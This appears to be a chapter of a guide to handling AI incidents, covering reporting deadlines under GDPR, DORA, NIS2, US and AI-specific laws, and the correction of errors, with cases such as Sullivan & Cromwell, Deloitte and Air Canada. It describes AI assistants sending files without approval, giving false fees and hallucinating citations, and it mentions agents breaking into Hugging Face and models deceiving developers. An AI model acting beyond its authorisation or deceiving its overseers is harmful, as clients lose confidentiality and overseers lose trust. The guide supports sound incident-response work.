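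The accounting firm can avoid both labels by writing out the causal chain and marking each part as established, inferred or unknown. The assistant could email any outside address without confirmation (established). The manager's instruction did not say where to send the papers (established). The assistant probably took the lender in the old thread to be the intended recipient (inferred). The reason it included the other client's two files will remain unknown until the vendor hands over the full context.

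## Who outside must be notified, and by when

The accounting firm may have to notify a regulator long before its vendor hands over the records that would explain why the assistant attached another client's files. Many legal deadlines start when an organisation learns of an incident, and the strictest are less than a day.

Few of these duties depend on whether an AI system was involved. They arise because personal data was lost or sent to the wrong person, an essential service failed, shareholders would want to know, or the organisation had agreed by contract to notify a client promptly. The first legal task is therefore to list what the incident affected and who it belonged to. The Harcourt email could trigger several duties at once, while the wrong pension fee triggers hardly any, although it may have cost customers more. The rules also differ by country, so a lawyer should confirm which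 ones apply.

### Personal data breaches

The GDPR imposes the broadest duty to notify. Britain kept a nearly identical version after leaving the EU, and that version would govern the London accounting firm. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, quotes the legal definition in a summary of its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). A personal data breach is a "breach of security" that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The result may be "accidental or unlawful", so a breach can occur without an attacker.

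The EDPB (2025) distinguishes three kinds of breach, and an AI agent can cause all of them:

| Kind of breach | What happens to the data | How an agent could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Someone sees or receives data without a right to it | It emails a client's files to the wrong lender |
| Integrity | Data changes by accident or without authority | It overwrites customers' addresses with old ones |
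| Availability | The organisation loses the data or access to it | It deletes a customer database, even if a backup later restores it |

A firm would have a weak case for arguing that nothing breached its "security" because the assistant used valid credentials. The GDPR's security duty explicitly covers accidental loss, and European regulators have long treated an email to the wrong person as a breach. The pension fee falls outside the definition because a general price is not personal data, but it would be a breach if the chatbot told one customer another customer's balance.

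The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, is responsible for notifying the authority. A *processor*, which handles data on a controller's behalf, must tell the controller without undue delay. The vendor of an AI assistant is usually a processor. An accounting firm is usually a controller when it gives tax advice, but may be a processor when it runs a client's payroll. If one of the two stray files is a payroll, the firm may have to tell the client at once and leave the client to notify the authority.

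The GDPR has separate tests for notifying the authority and telling the people affected, as the EDPB's *Personal data breaches* notes:

- **The authority.** Under Article 33, the controller must notify it without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The exception is a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A late notice has to give reasons for the delay.
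- **The people affected.** Under Article 34, the controller must tell them without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. There is no fixed number of hours. The controller need not tell them if encryption made the data unreadable or if later steps removed the high risk. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, a public announcement can replace individual messages.

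In the Harcourt case, whether the firm must notify anyone depends on what the two files contain and who has them. A set of company accounts that names only the directors might pose almost no risk to anyone, especially if the lender deletes it unopened. A payroll with bank details is riskier, and the firm would probably have to notify the authority and perhaps the employees too. If the firm still doesn't know what was in the files by the third day, it should notify the authority, because it has no basis for calling a risk unlikely. The EDPB expects the firm to record the breach in a register whether or not it notifies anyone.

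The 72 hours start when the controller is aware of the breach, which European regulators take to mean being reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller can briefly check whether the report is true before the 72 hours start, but it cannot delay the start until it has fully investigated why the agent acted.

### Proposed changes to the 72-hour rule

The EU may soon relax this duty but has not done so yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring controllers to notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a *high* risk, and giving them 96 hours to do so (LexBlog, 2025). The proposal would also introduce a common EU template, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Organisations would report incidents under the GDPR and several other EU laws through a single portal,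 according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package*.

EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the Parliament come next, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. On 3 November, Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reported that no right or obligation had yet changed. A controller therefore still has 72 hours and must apply the lower threshold. If the proposal becomes law, a controller would no longer have to notify an EU authority about a misdirected file that poses only a modest risk. British firms would keep the present rule unless the UK Parliament changed it too.

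The names are easy to confuse. The "Digital Omnibus on AI", which the EU adopted in July 2026, amended the AI Act. The reform of data breach rules is in a separate part of the package and is still a proposal.

### Financial firms and essential services

Since January 2025, banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU have had to report major technology incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Its definition of an incident fits unauthorised actions by AI unusually well, because it covers events "unplanned by the financial entity" that compromise the security of its network and information systems and harm its data or services. For example, a bank's AI agent deleting customer records without authorisation would be an unplanned event.

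Only major incidents must be reported. An incident without a malicious intruder counts as major only if it affected critical services and crossed at least two further thresholds, such as affecting more than 10% of the clients who use the service or costing more than €100,000. Malicious access that may lead to data losses can qualify without a second threshold.

The firm sends its financial supervisor a first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If it classifies the incident after those 24 hours, it has four hours from that point. The firm needs to have the form ready before an incident occurs, because four hours is too short to start looking for it. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report.

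The NIS2 Directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and some kinds of manufacturing, along with some smaller ones. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* quotes the directive's definition of an incident, which is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The definition does not mention an attacker. An organisation must report a *significant* incident, meaning one that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that notification. The early warning must state whether the organisation suspects a malicious or unlawful act. If an AI agent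 misbehaved, the organisation may have to say on the first day that it has found no sign of such an act so far.

NIS2 is a directive, so the details depend on each country's law. A factory whose agent starts an unapproved production run might have to report it if the disruption is severe. The accounting firm is probably outside the directive.

Neither law would normally cover a chatbot that quotes an old fee. The systems stayed up, and nobody altered or leaked any data.

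The supplier may have a separate duty to report. Since 11 September 2026, the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report severe incidents that affect the security of those products. The customer does not have to make this report, but a supplier preparing one may unexpectedly ask the customer for facts.

### American breach laws

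Every American state has a data breach law, generally narrower than the GDPR. These laws protect listed combinations of data, such as a name with a social security number, and most apply only when somebody acquires the data without authorisation. An agent that sends payroll data to the wrong person can therefore cause a breach, but deleting the same data usually does not count as one.

California requires businesses to tell affected residents within 30 calendar days of discovering a data breach, a limit that took effect in January 2026. If more than 500 residents are affected, the business must also send the state's attorney general a copy of the notice within 15 days of notifying them. New York also allows 30 days, and its law covers unauthorised access to data as well as its acquisition. Other states set longer limits or don't specify a number of days.

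New York's law exempts a business from notifying the people affected if the disclosure was inadvertent, the persons who made it had authority to access the data, and misuse or harm is unlikely. The business must record in writing its decision that the exemption applies and keep the record for five years. The exemption is worded for mistakes made by a person, so it fits the Harcourt email awkwardly. A firm could argue that the manager made the disclosure using the assistant as a tool, but that argument is untested and nobody should rely on it without legal advice.

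The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule treats an American accounting firm that prepares tax returns as a financial institution. The firm must therefore also notify the Commission within 30 days of discovering that someone acquired unencrypted information about at least 500 customers without the customers' authorisation.

### Disclosure to investors

Companies listed in the United States must disclose a material cybersecurity incident on a public form, the 8-K, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, rather than of discovering it. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

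The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the systems or the information in them. When it adopted this definition in 2023, the SEC explained that an accident, such as the accidental exposure of customer data, can qualify even if no malicious activity is confirmed. An AI agent's unapproved disclosure can therefore count as an incident.

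It is less clear that every unapproved action counts, because the rule doesn't say who must have authorised an occurrence. If an agent deletes a live database using valid credentials, the company would be unwise to treat those credentials as a reason not to disclose, since the deletion plainly jeopardises the data. In most cases, though, materiality will settle the question first, since an incident such as nine misdirected files rarely matters to the shareholders of a large company.

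### A "serious incident" under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a reporting duty specific to AI. Like the Act's logging rules, it applies only to *high-risk* systems, which also include safety components of some regulated products. It would therefore probably not cover the accounting firm's assistant or the pension chatbot.

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these results:

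- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- an infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is narrower than the OECD's definition of an AI incident. The European Commission's draft guidance narrows the third item further, to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Damage to property should normally exceed 5% of the purchase price to count. Irreversible disruption can include the loss of patient data or financial records that nobody can reliably restore, so an agent deleting such data at a hospital could qualify.

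Harm can be indirect. In one of the guidance's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on that reading, and the patient suffers. But the guidance would exclude incidents caused by a user's unexpected errors, so a provider may have a legal as well as a commercial reason to blame the customer.

The *provider*, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, must report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises such products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the time limits in Article 73:

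| Type of serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| General rule | 15 days after awareness |
| A death | 10 days after awareness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness |

These deadlines are outer limits. Under the general rule, the provider must report immediately once it has established that the AI system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It may send an incomplete report first, which the draft guidance recommends when nobody can tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible. In the PocketOS deletion, for example, the data seemed lost on the Saturday but was recovered within days.

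The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system. If it identifies a serious incident, Article 26(5) requires it to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the deployer, with the necessary changes. The deployer must also suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions.

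It is somewhat unclear whose awareness starts the reporting period. Article 73 refers to awareness by the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer", while the draft guidance counts from when the provider becomes aware. A deployer that waits a week before contacting the provider may therefore use up half of the provider's time to report.

### The ban on altering the system first

The provider must investigate a serious incident, but Article 73(6) requires it to inform the authorities before the investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

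The Commission's draft interprets this broadly. The changes it treats as relevant include software updates and new settings in the parts involved, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring and edited logs. Many quick repairs would qualify. Rewriting a system prompt to see whether the fault disappears clearly would, unless engineers do it in a separate copy.

Article 73(6) does not conflict with containment, because the provider only has to inform the authorities of the change and need not wait for their permission. It can send a short message, save the existing settings and then make the change. If people are still being harmed, it should stop the harm at once and inform the authorities at the same time. The article restricts investigations, and it would be unreasonable to read it as requiring a provider to leave a dangerous system running. The guidance would be more useful if it included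 this point explicitly.

The ban is addressed to providers. A deployer that has to report in the provider's place would probably have to observe it too.

### When the AI Act's reporting duties start to bind

In practice, Article 73 does not yet require anyone to report an incident, although the text gets there by an indirect route.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of deployers. These sections apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products listed in Annex I. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the amendment doesn't postpone it. On a literal reading, it has applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the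 Act took effect.

But Article 73 concerns only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet, so the duty does not yet cover any system. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, explicitly gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* supports this reading, as it does not list incident reporting among the rules enforceable from August 2026. The reading seems right, though a clause naming Article 73 would have removed the doubt.

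Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool that a company installs in 2026 and does not significantly redesign might never fall under the reporting duty. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The guidance is not final either, as far as public sources show. The Commission published the draft in September 2025, and its announcement, *AI Act* (2025), still gives the old starting date of August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the amendments appeared in July 2026, notes that the final version had still not appeared. Many compliance guides from 2025 repeat the old date, so a guide's publication date is worth checking.

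### Duties of the largest AI developers

Some AI-specific reporting duties already apply, but they fall on companies that build the most powerful models. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Providers then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

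After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company informed the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). The paper argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. An organisation that only uses AI therefore cannot assume that a regulator will hear of every serious failure in its supplier's models.

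Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with the most computing power, to report critical safety incidents. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Examples include a death or injury that follows from loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large frontier developers 72 hours to report.

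Neither law requires an accounting firm to notify anyone if it sends files to the wrong lender. The firm's software vendor has no duty to notify either, unless it also trains a frontier model.

### Clients, insurers and professional regulators

For many organisations, a contract sets the shortest deadline. Client contracts often require notice of a security or confidentiality incident within 24 or 48 hours, and they may define an incident more broadly than any statute. Company accounts that contain no personal data can still be confidential, so the Harcourt email could breach the firm's promise to the second client even if the GDPR requires no notice. The firm should also read its agreement with Harcourt, because it also sent Harcourt's seven files to the lender without approval.

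A contract's notice deadline may run from the event or from its discovery. If a client's contract requires notice within 24 hours of the *occurrence*, a faulty email the AI system sends on Friday evening puts the firm in breach on Saturday, before anyone knows about the error. Firms should negotiate for a deadline that runs from discovery.

Insurers want to hear early, and late notice can cost the policyholder its cover. Two policies are likely to matter:

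- **Cyber insurance** may pay for lawyers, investigators and letters to the people affected. Some policies cover accidental disclosures, while others require an intrusion. The insurer may insist on specialists from its own list, so the firm should call before it hires anyone.
- **Professional indemnity insurance** covers claims that clients bring over mistakes in the firm's work. It is the more likely policy for the wrong pension fee. Such policies usually require notice of *circumstances* that could lead to a claim, even if nobody has complained yet. They normally cover claims that arrive during the policy year, so it is dangerous to leave an incident unreported when the policy is about to expire.

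Many policies also forbid the policyholder to admit liability or settle without the insurer's consent. An employee who promises refunds to fifteen pension customers may be right to do so but still cause a dispute with the insurer. The firm can report facts and apologise for the inconvenience while it asks for consent. It should also check the policy's exclusions, since some insurers now exclude claims arising from generative AI.

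Professional and sector regulators tend to require "prompt" notice rather than set a deadline in hours. Solicitors in England must report facts that could amount to a serious breach of their regulator's rules and must be open with clients when things go wrong. A British financial firm must tell the Financial Conduct Authority immediately about certain matters that could seriously harm customers.

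The wrong pension fee may have to be reported under a rule that applies whether or not a computer was involved. Section 70 of Britain's Pensions Act 2004 requires people who help to administer a pension scheme to report a breach of pensions law to the Pensions Regulator if it is likely to be of material significance to the regulator. They must report it in writing as soon as reasonably practicable. Whether a wrong quote breaks such a law depends on what the scheme had to tell its members. A single £125 overcharge would hardly be significant, but hundreds of transfers based on a false figure might be.

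### An email sent on Friday and noticed on Monday

In this version of the Harcourt case, the assistant sends the files at 17.58 on Friday 9 October 2026, and nobody notices. At 09.10 on Monday 12 October, the manager opens the sent folder and sees the other client's name on two attachments.

By then 63 hours and 12 minutes have passed since the email was sent. The GDPR's clock starts when the firm becomes aware of the breach, so the firm has until 09.10 on Thursday 15 October. If the clock had started when the email was sent, the firm would have less than nine hours left. Weekends count towards the deadline, but this one fell before the clock started.

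The table applies other rules to the same times. No single organisation would owe all of these notices, and each row assumes the incident meets that rule's threshold.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, first notification | The firm classifies the incident as major, say on Monday at 13.00 | Monday 12 October, 17.00 |
| NIS2, early warning | Awareness, Monday 09.10 | Tuesday 13 October, 09.10 |
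| Client contract with 24 hours from discovery | Discovery, Monday 09.10 | Tuesday 13 October, 09.10 |
| GDPR, notice to the authority | Awareness, Monday 09.10 | Thursday 15 October, 09.10 |
| NIS2, fuller notification | Awareness, Monday 09.10 | Thursday 15 October, 09.10 |
| DORA, intermediate report | First notification, sent Monday at 17.00 | Thursday 15 October, 17.00 |
| SEC, Form 8-K | The company decides on Wednesday 14 October that the incident is material | Tuesday 20 October |
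| AI Act, general limit for a provider (not yet binding) | Awareness, Monday 12 October | Tuesday 27 October |
| California and New York, notice to residents | Discovery, Monday 12 October | Wednesday 11 November |
| NIS2, final report | Fuller notification, sent Thursday 15 October | Sunday 15 November, subject to national rules on weekends |
| DORA, final report | Intermediate report, sent Thursday 15 October | Monday 16 November at noon, because the 15th is a Sunday |

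Under a 1971 EU regulation on calculating periods of time, the hour in which a period starts does not count. An organisation in the EU could therefore argue that its GDPR deadline is 10.00 on Thursday, but it would be foolish to plan on the extra fifty minutes.

The starting time is easier to dispute than the arithmetic. Suppose the lender had replied on Saturday morning, "I think you sent me someone else's accounts", and nobody read the message until Monday. The firm can say that nobody there was aware until then, but a regulator may ask why nobody was reading replies over the weekend when the firm's software sends email at all hours. The log should record when the message arrived and when someone read it, and the firm should aim to notify on Monday or Tuesday so that the disputed starting time doesn't matter.

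### What a first notice can say before anyone knows the cause

A first notice does not have to explain why the AI acted as it did. Under the GDPR, a notice to the authority describes the breach, the kinds and approximate numbers of people and records affected, the likely consequences, and the measures taken or planned, and it names a contact person. The controller may supply this information in stages.

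On Monday afternoon, the accounting firm could write:

> At 17.58 on Friday 9 October, an AI assistant that our staff use emailed nine files to an outside lender. We have found no record that anyone approved the email. Two files belong to another client and include the names and salaries of about 40 employees, who could suffer embarrassment or fraud if the data spreads. We discovered this at 09.10 today. We have switched the assistant off and asked the lender to delete the files without opening them. The lender has not yet replied. We do not know whether anyone has opened the files, why the assistant attached them, or whether it sent similar emails. We are searching our mail logs and will update you by 17.00 on Wednesday. You can reach our operations manager on the number below.

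In the notice, the firm separates what it knows from what it doesn't and promises an update at a time it can meet. It avoids the labels "AI error" and "user error", and any reassurance it cannot yet support, such as "this was an isolated case". It should not attach the stray files.

The same facts can go into the other notices, with some additions. The insurer needs the policy number and the names of anyone who might claim. An employee whose salary was misdirected needs plain language and advice on what to do, such as watching for fraudulent calls. A client with a contractual right to notice may also want the firm to preserve particular records. One person should keep the master version, so that the firm does not tell the regulator "about 40 employees" and the insurer "a handful".

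The firm should send each notice by a method that provides a receipt, and should record the time in the evidence log. Internal approval should take minutes, and the contact list should already include the people who can give it.

### Summary of triggers and deadlines

| Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Who owes the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority | Without undue delay, where feasible within 72 hours of awareness | Controller |
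| Personal data breach likely to cause high risk | People affected | Without undue delay | Controller |
| Personal data breach at a processor | Controller | Without undue delay | Processor, often the AI vendor |
| Major technology incident under DORA | Financial supervisor | 4 hours from classification and normally no later than 24 from awareness; then 72 hours; then one month | Financial firm in the EU |
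| Significant incident under NIS2 | National cyber response team or authority | 24 hours; 72 hours; then one month | Organisation in a listed sector |
| Severe security incident in a digital product | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours; 72 hours; then one month | Manufacturer |
| Unauthorised acquisition of listed personal data under US state law | Residents, and often the state attorney general | 30 days to residents in California and New York; other states vary | Business that owns or licenses the data |
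| Material cybersecurity incident | Investors, through the SEC | Four business days after deciding that it is material | Company listed in the US |
| Serious incident with high-risk AI | Market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | At most 15, 10 or 2 days; from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider |
| Deployer identifies such an incident | Provider first, then importer or distributor and authorities | Immediately; from the same dates | Deployer |
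| Serious incident with a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office | 2 to 15 days | Model provider |
| Critical safety incident with a frontier model | California or New York state authorities | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent. New York: 72 hours, from January 2027 | Frontier developer; in New York, only large ones |
| Event that a contract lists | Client or business partner | As agreed, often 24 to 48 hours | Organisation that made the promise |
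| Loss or circumstances that could lead to a claim | Insurer | As the policy requires, often as soon as practicable, and before it expires | Policyholder |
| Serious breach of professional or sector rules | Professional or sector regulator | Usually promptly or immediately | Regulated person or firm |

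## Correcting errors that reached clients or the public

An outage usually stops doing harm once the service is back, but people keep relying on a false statement until somebody tells them it is false. Even if the pension administrator sends every notice on time, deletes the old price list and puts the chatbot back online, fifteen customers will still have the wrong fee of £25 in writing. Some may be comparing it with another company's charges, or may have passed it on to a relative.

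The incident record needs two closing dates, one for the day the system worked again and one for the day the last affected person received a correction. If the record has only one date field, staff will close the incident when the engineers finish the repair.

### The correction procedure

1. Keep the exact text and list everyone who received it. "We misquoted the fee" is too vague to work from. One customer may have read "the fee is £25" and another "the fee is usually around £25", and the second had more reason to check.
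2. Stop further copies. The same figure may be in saved replies, the call centre's script or a newsletter due out on Friday.
3. Establish the true position. Whoever is responsible for the fee schedule confirms in writing what the fee is and since when. It is better to lose a day here than to send a correction that needs correcting.
4. Work out who may have acted on the statement. Transfer records show which of the fifteen customers have transferred, which have started and which only asked.
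5. Correct the statement through the same channel, at least as visibly as the original. A customer may never open the chat window again, so a chatbot's error also needs an email or a letter.
6. Offer a remedy, after checking whether the insurer has to consent.
7. Check earlier work for the same error.

Customers who have started a transfer but not finished it should hear about the error first, because they can still change their minds before they lose any money. Refunds to customers who have already lost money can wait a couple of days without losing value.

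If the error was on a public page, the organisation should correct the page and add a dated note of what changed. Without the note, readers who saved the old version cannot tell which version is right, and the change looks like concealment to anyone who compares the two.

### Sullivan & Cromwell, April 2026

One of Wall Street's oldest law firms went through most of these steps in public. The firm represents the court-appointed liquidators of companies linked to the Prince Group, which American authorities describe as a transnational criminal organisation. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in the US bankruptcy court in Manhattan, asking for provisional protection of the companies' assets. Some of the motion's citations and quotations were AI hallucinations.

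Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors. Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring practice, learned of them on the evening of Thursday 16 April. He phoned Boies Schiller on Friday to thank them and apologise, and wrote to the judge on Saturday.

In that letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) told the court that the errors included AI hallucinations, that lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policies, and that its ordinary citation check had missed them. Dietderich took responsibility and apologised on behalf of the whole team. The firm had rechecked every filing in the case, and it promised a corrected motion later that day, with a redline marking each change.

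A three-page schedule of errors came with the letter. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* gives the total as around three dozen, following The New York Times. The schedule has 42 entries, some of which correct more than one error. Half the entries concern the motion, and the rest concern five other documents, where the firm attributed the errors to people rather than AI.

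Many entries only fix a page number, but at least one affected the argument. The original motion quoted the Bankruptcy Code as allowing relief "on an ex parte basis", meaning without hearing the other side first. The corrected version drops the quotation. The opposing lawyers had already objected that the Code did not say this.

Chief Judge Martin Glenn granted the corrected motion on 23 April, the day after a hearing, in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief*. The opinion did not mention the AI errors or impose a sanction. It cited *Soundview Elite*, a precedent whose volume, page and year the firm had got wrong in the original motion. The court formally recognised the British Virgin Islands proceedings on 11 June, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Represents Joint Provisional Liquidators of Prince Group in Global Recovery Efforts* (2026).

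The firm's correction was fast and unusually complete. The judge could see each error and its replacement, and the firm disclosed mistakes that nobody had accused it of making. It probably could not have rechecked a set of filings this size in much less than two days.

The letter is weaker in three respects. About a third of it describes the firm's training and policies, including the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". A judge deciding on sanctions may want to know this, but to most readers it would sound like a defence. A client who received such a letter would also want to know how the errors got in, but Dietderich did not explain which tool the lawyers had used or why the check had failed.

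Dietderich also said that the firm's other filings contained no AI-related errors. But the schedule corrects the subtitles of two human rights reports cited in a sworn declaration, one report from the United Nations and one from Amnesty International. The wrong subtitles were plausible and close to the subject, which is typical of a language model's mistakes, although a person working from memory could make them too. The letter gives no reason for ruling AI out, so it would have been safer to write "We have found no sign that AI caused these."

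The third weakness is that the letter describes a recheck of this case alone. If the cause was a habit of the people who drafted the motion, their other cases needed checking too.

### How much an apology helps in court

A prompt, full apology may not prevent a sanction. Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reports that the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger and one of its attorneys apologised for AI errors and asked not to be sanctioned. The judge did not sanction the firm but ordered the attorney to pay $2,500, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

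In another Delaware case, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for it (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). A Connecticut lawyer expressed remorse and promised better checks but still had to pay $3,500 because the judge found "subjective bad faith" (Law360, *Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors*). An apology seems to help most when the person was careless rather than dishonest, though a handful of reported cases cannot establish that.

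Courts also consider what the error cost other people. A New York judge ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, and noted that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. It is sensible to offer to pay for the time others spent finding an error, though Dietderich's letter contains no such offer.

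Boies Schiller had been in the same position the previous September. Partner John Kucera asked to file a corrected brief in a case against the Church of Scientology after AI errors turned up in the original. ABA Journal's *Citation errors and hallucinated case turn up in Boies Schiller brief* quotes his declaration: "I am embarrassed by and very much regret these errors." He also said he was the partner who oversaw the work.

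A firm cannot pass this responsibility to a contractor. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, describes an Alberta appeal in which an outside contractor had drafted a document containing false citations. The court held that the lawyer who filed it "bears ultimate responsibility".

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Deloitte Australia's correction in 2025 took much longer. In July the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a Deloitte report on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for it. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Australian Financial Review reported the problems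 in August.

A corrected version appeared in early October. It disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, for part of the work. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the substance and the recommendations had not changed.

That may be true, but readers had little reason to accept it without checking. A government that pays for an expert review is paying for the evidence as well as the recommendations, and some of the evidence did not exist. Sullivan & Cromwell's schedule let the judge see which corrections mattered. Deloitte could have done the same for its readers by listing each removed source beside the finding it had supported.

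The late disclosure probably did as much damage as the errors. If Deloitte had described its use of AI in July, the August coverage would have been about poor checking, but by October it was also about Deloitte's failure to mention the AI.

### Whether a business must answer for what its AI says

The best-known ruling on this question came from a small dispute with Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund but admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered a C$200 coupon.

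Moffatt took Air Canada to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which ruled in February 2024. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and that Moffatt did not have to check those answers against the site's fixed pages. The award was C$650.88 plus interest and fees, according to Tom's Guide's *Air Canada tried to claim it wasn't responsible*. Paying the refund when Moffatt first asked would have cost the airline less than defending the claim and would have drawn little publicity.

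The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but two German courts reached similar results in 2026. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for its website chatbot's misrepresentations and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. On 9 June, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for AI summaries above its search results that falsely linked two publishers to scams. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) notes Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google said it planned to appeal, according to London Mercury's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*, so the ruling may not stand.

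A Chinese court, by contrast, did not hold a developer to its chatbot's promise. The chatbot had given a user named Liang false information about university admissions and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. City News Service reports that Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost at first instance. The court reasoned that AI has no legal capacity and cannot express a legally recognised intention, so the promise was not a binding offer.

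The cases can be reconciled, because the outcome seems to depend on whether the customer had good reason to believe the statement carried the company's authority. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about the airline's own fares, a subject on which customers reasonably expect an airline to be right. Liang was using a general chatbot, and no sensible user would take its offer of 100,000 yuan for company policy.

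Under the American doctrine of apparent authority, a business can be bound by a deal that an employee had no permission to make if the business led the customer to believe the employee had it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* considers how this would apply to a shop whose chatbot issued a code for an 80% discount. The customer paid a deposit on a large order, and the owner refunded it, cancelled the order and explained that the code was not valid. A court might well have accepted that outcome because a discount that large should make a customer suspicious, but it would be much harder for the shop to refuse to honour a 10% code.

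Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it, since a company would already be liable for the same mistakes by its human writers. The comparison works well for false statements but is less convincing for promises, because a persistent customer can coax a chatbot into an absurd offer, which would rarely work on a shop assistant. Consumer regulators may not wait for courts to settle the details. Katie Hass, who directs Utah's consumer protection division, said in KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* that "the chatbot did it" would not excuse deceptive practices.

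None of these rulings binds an English court, but the pension administrator would be unwise to rely on a warning under the chat window that AI makes mistakes, because the fee was the administrator's own and was quoted on its own website.

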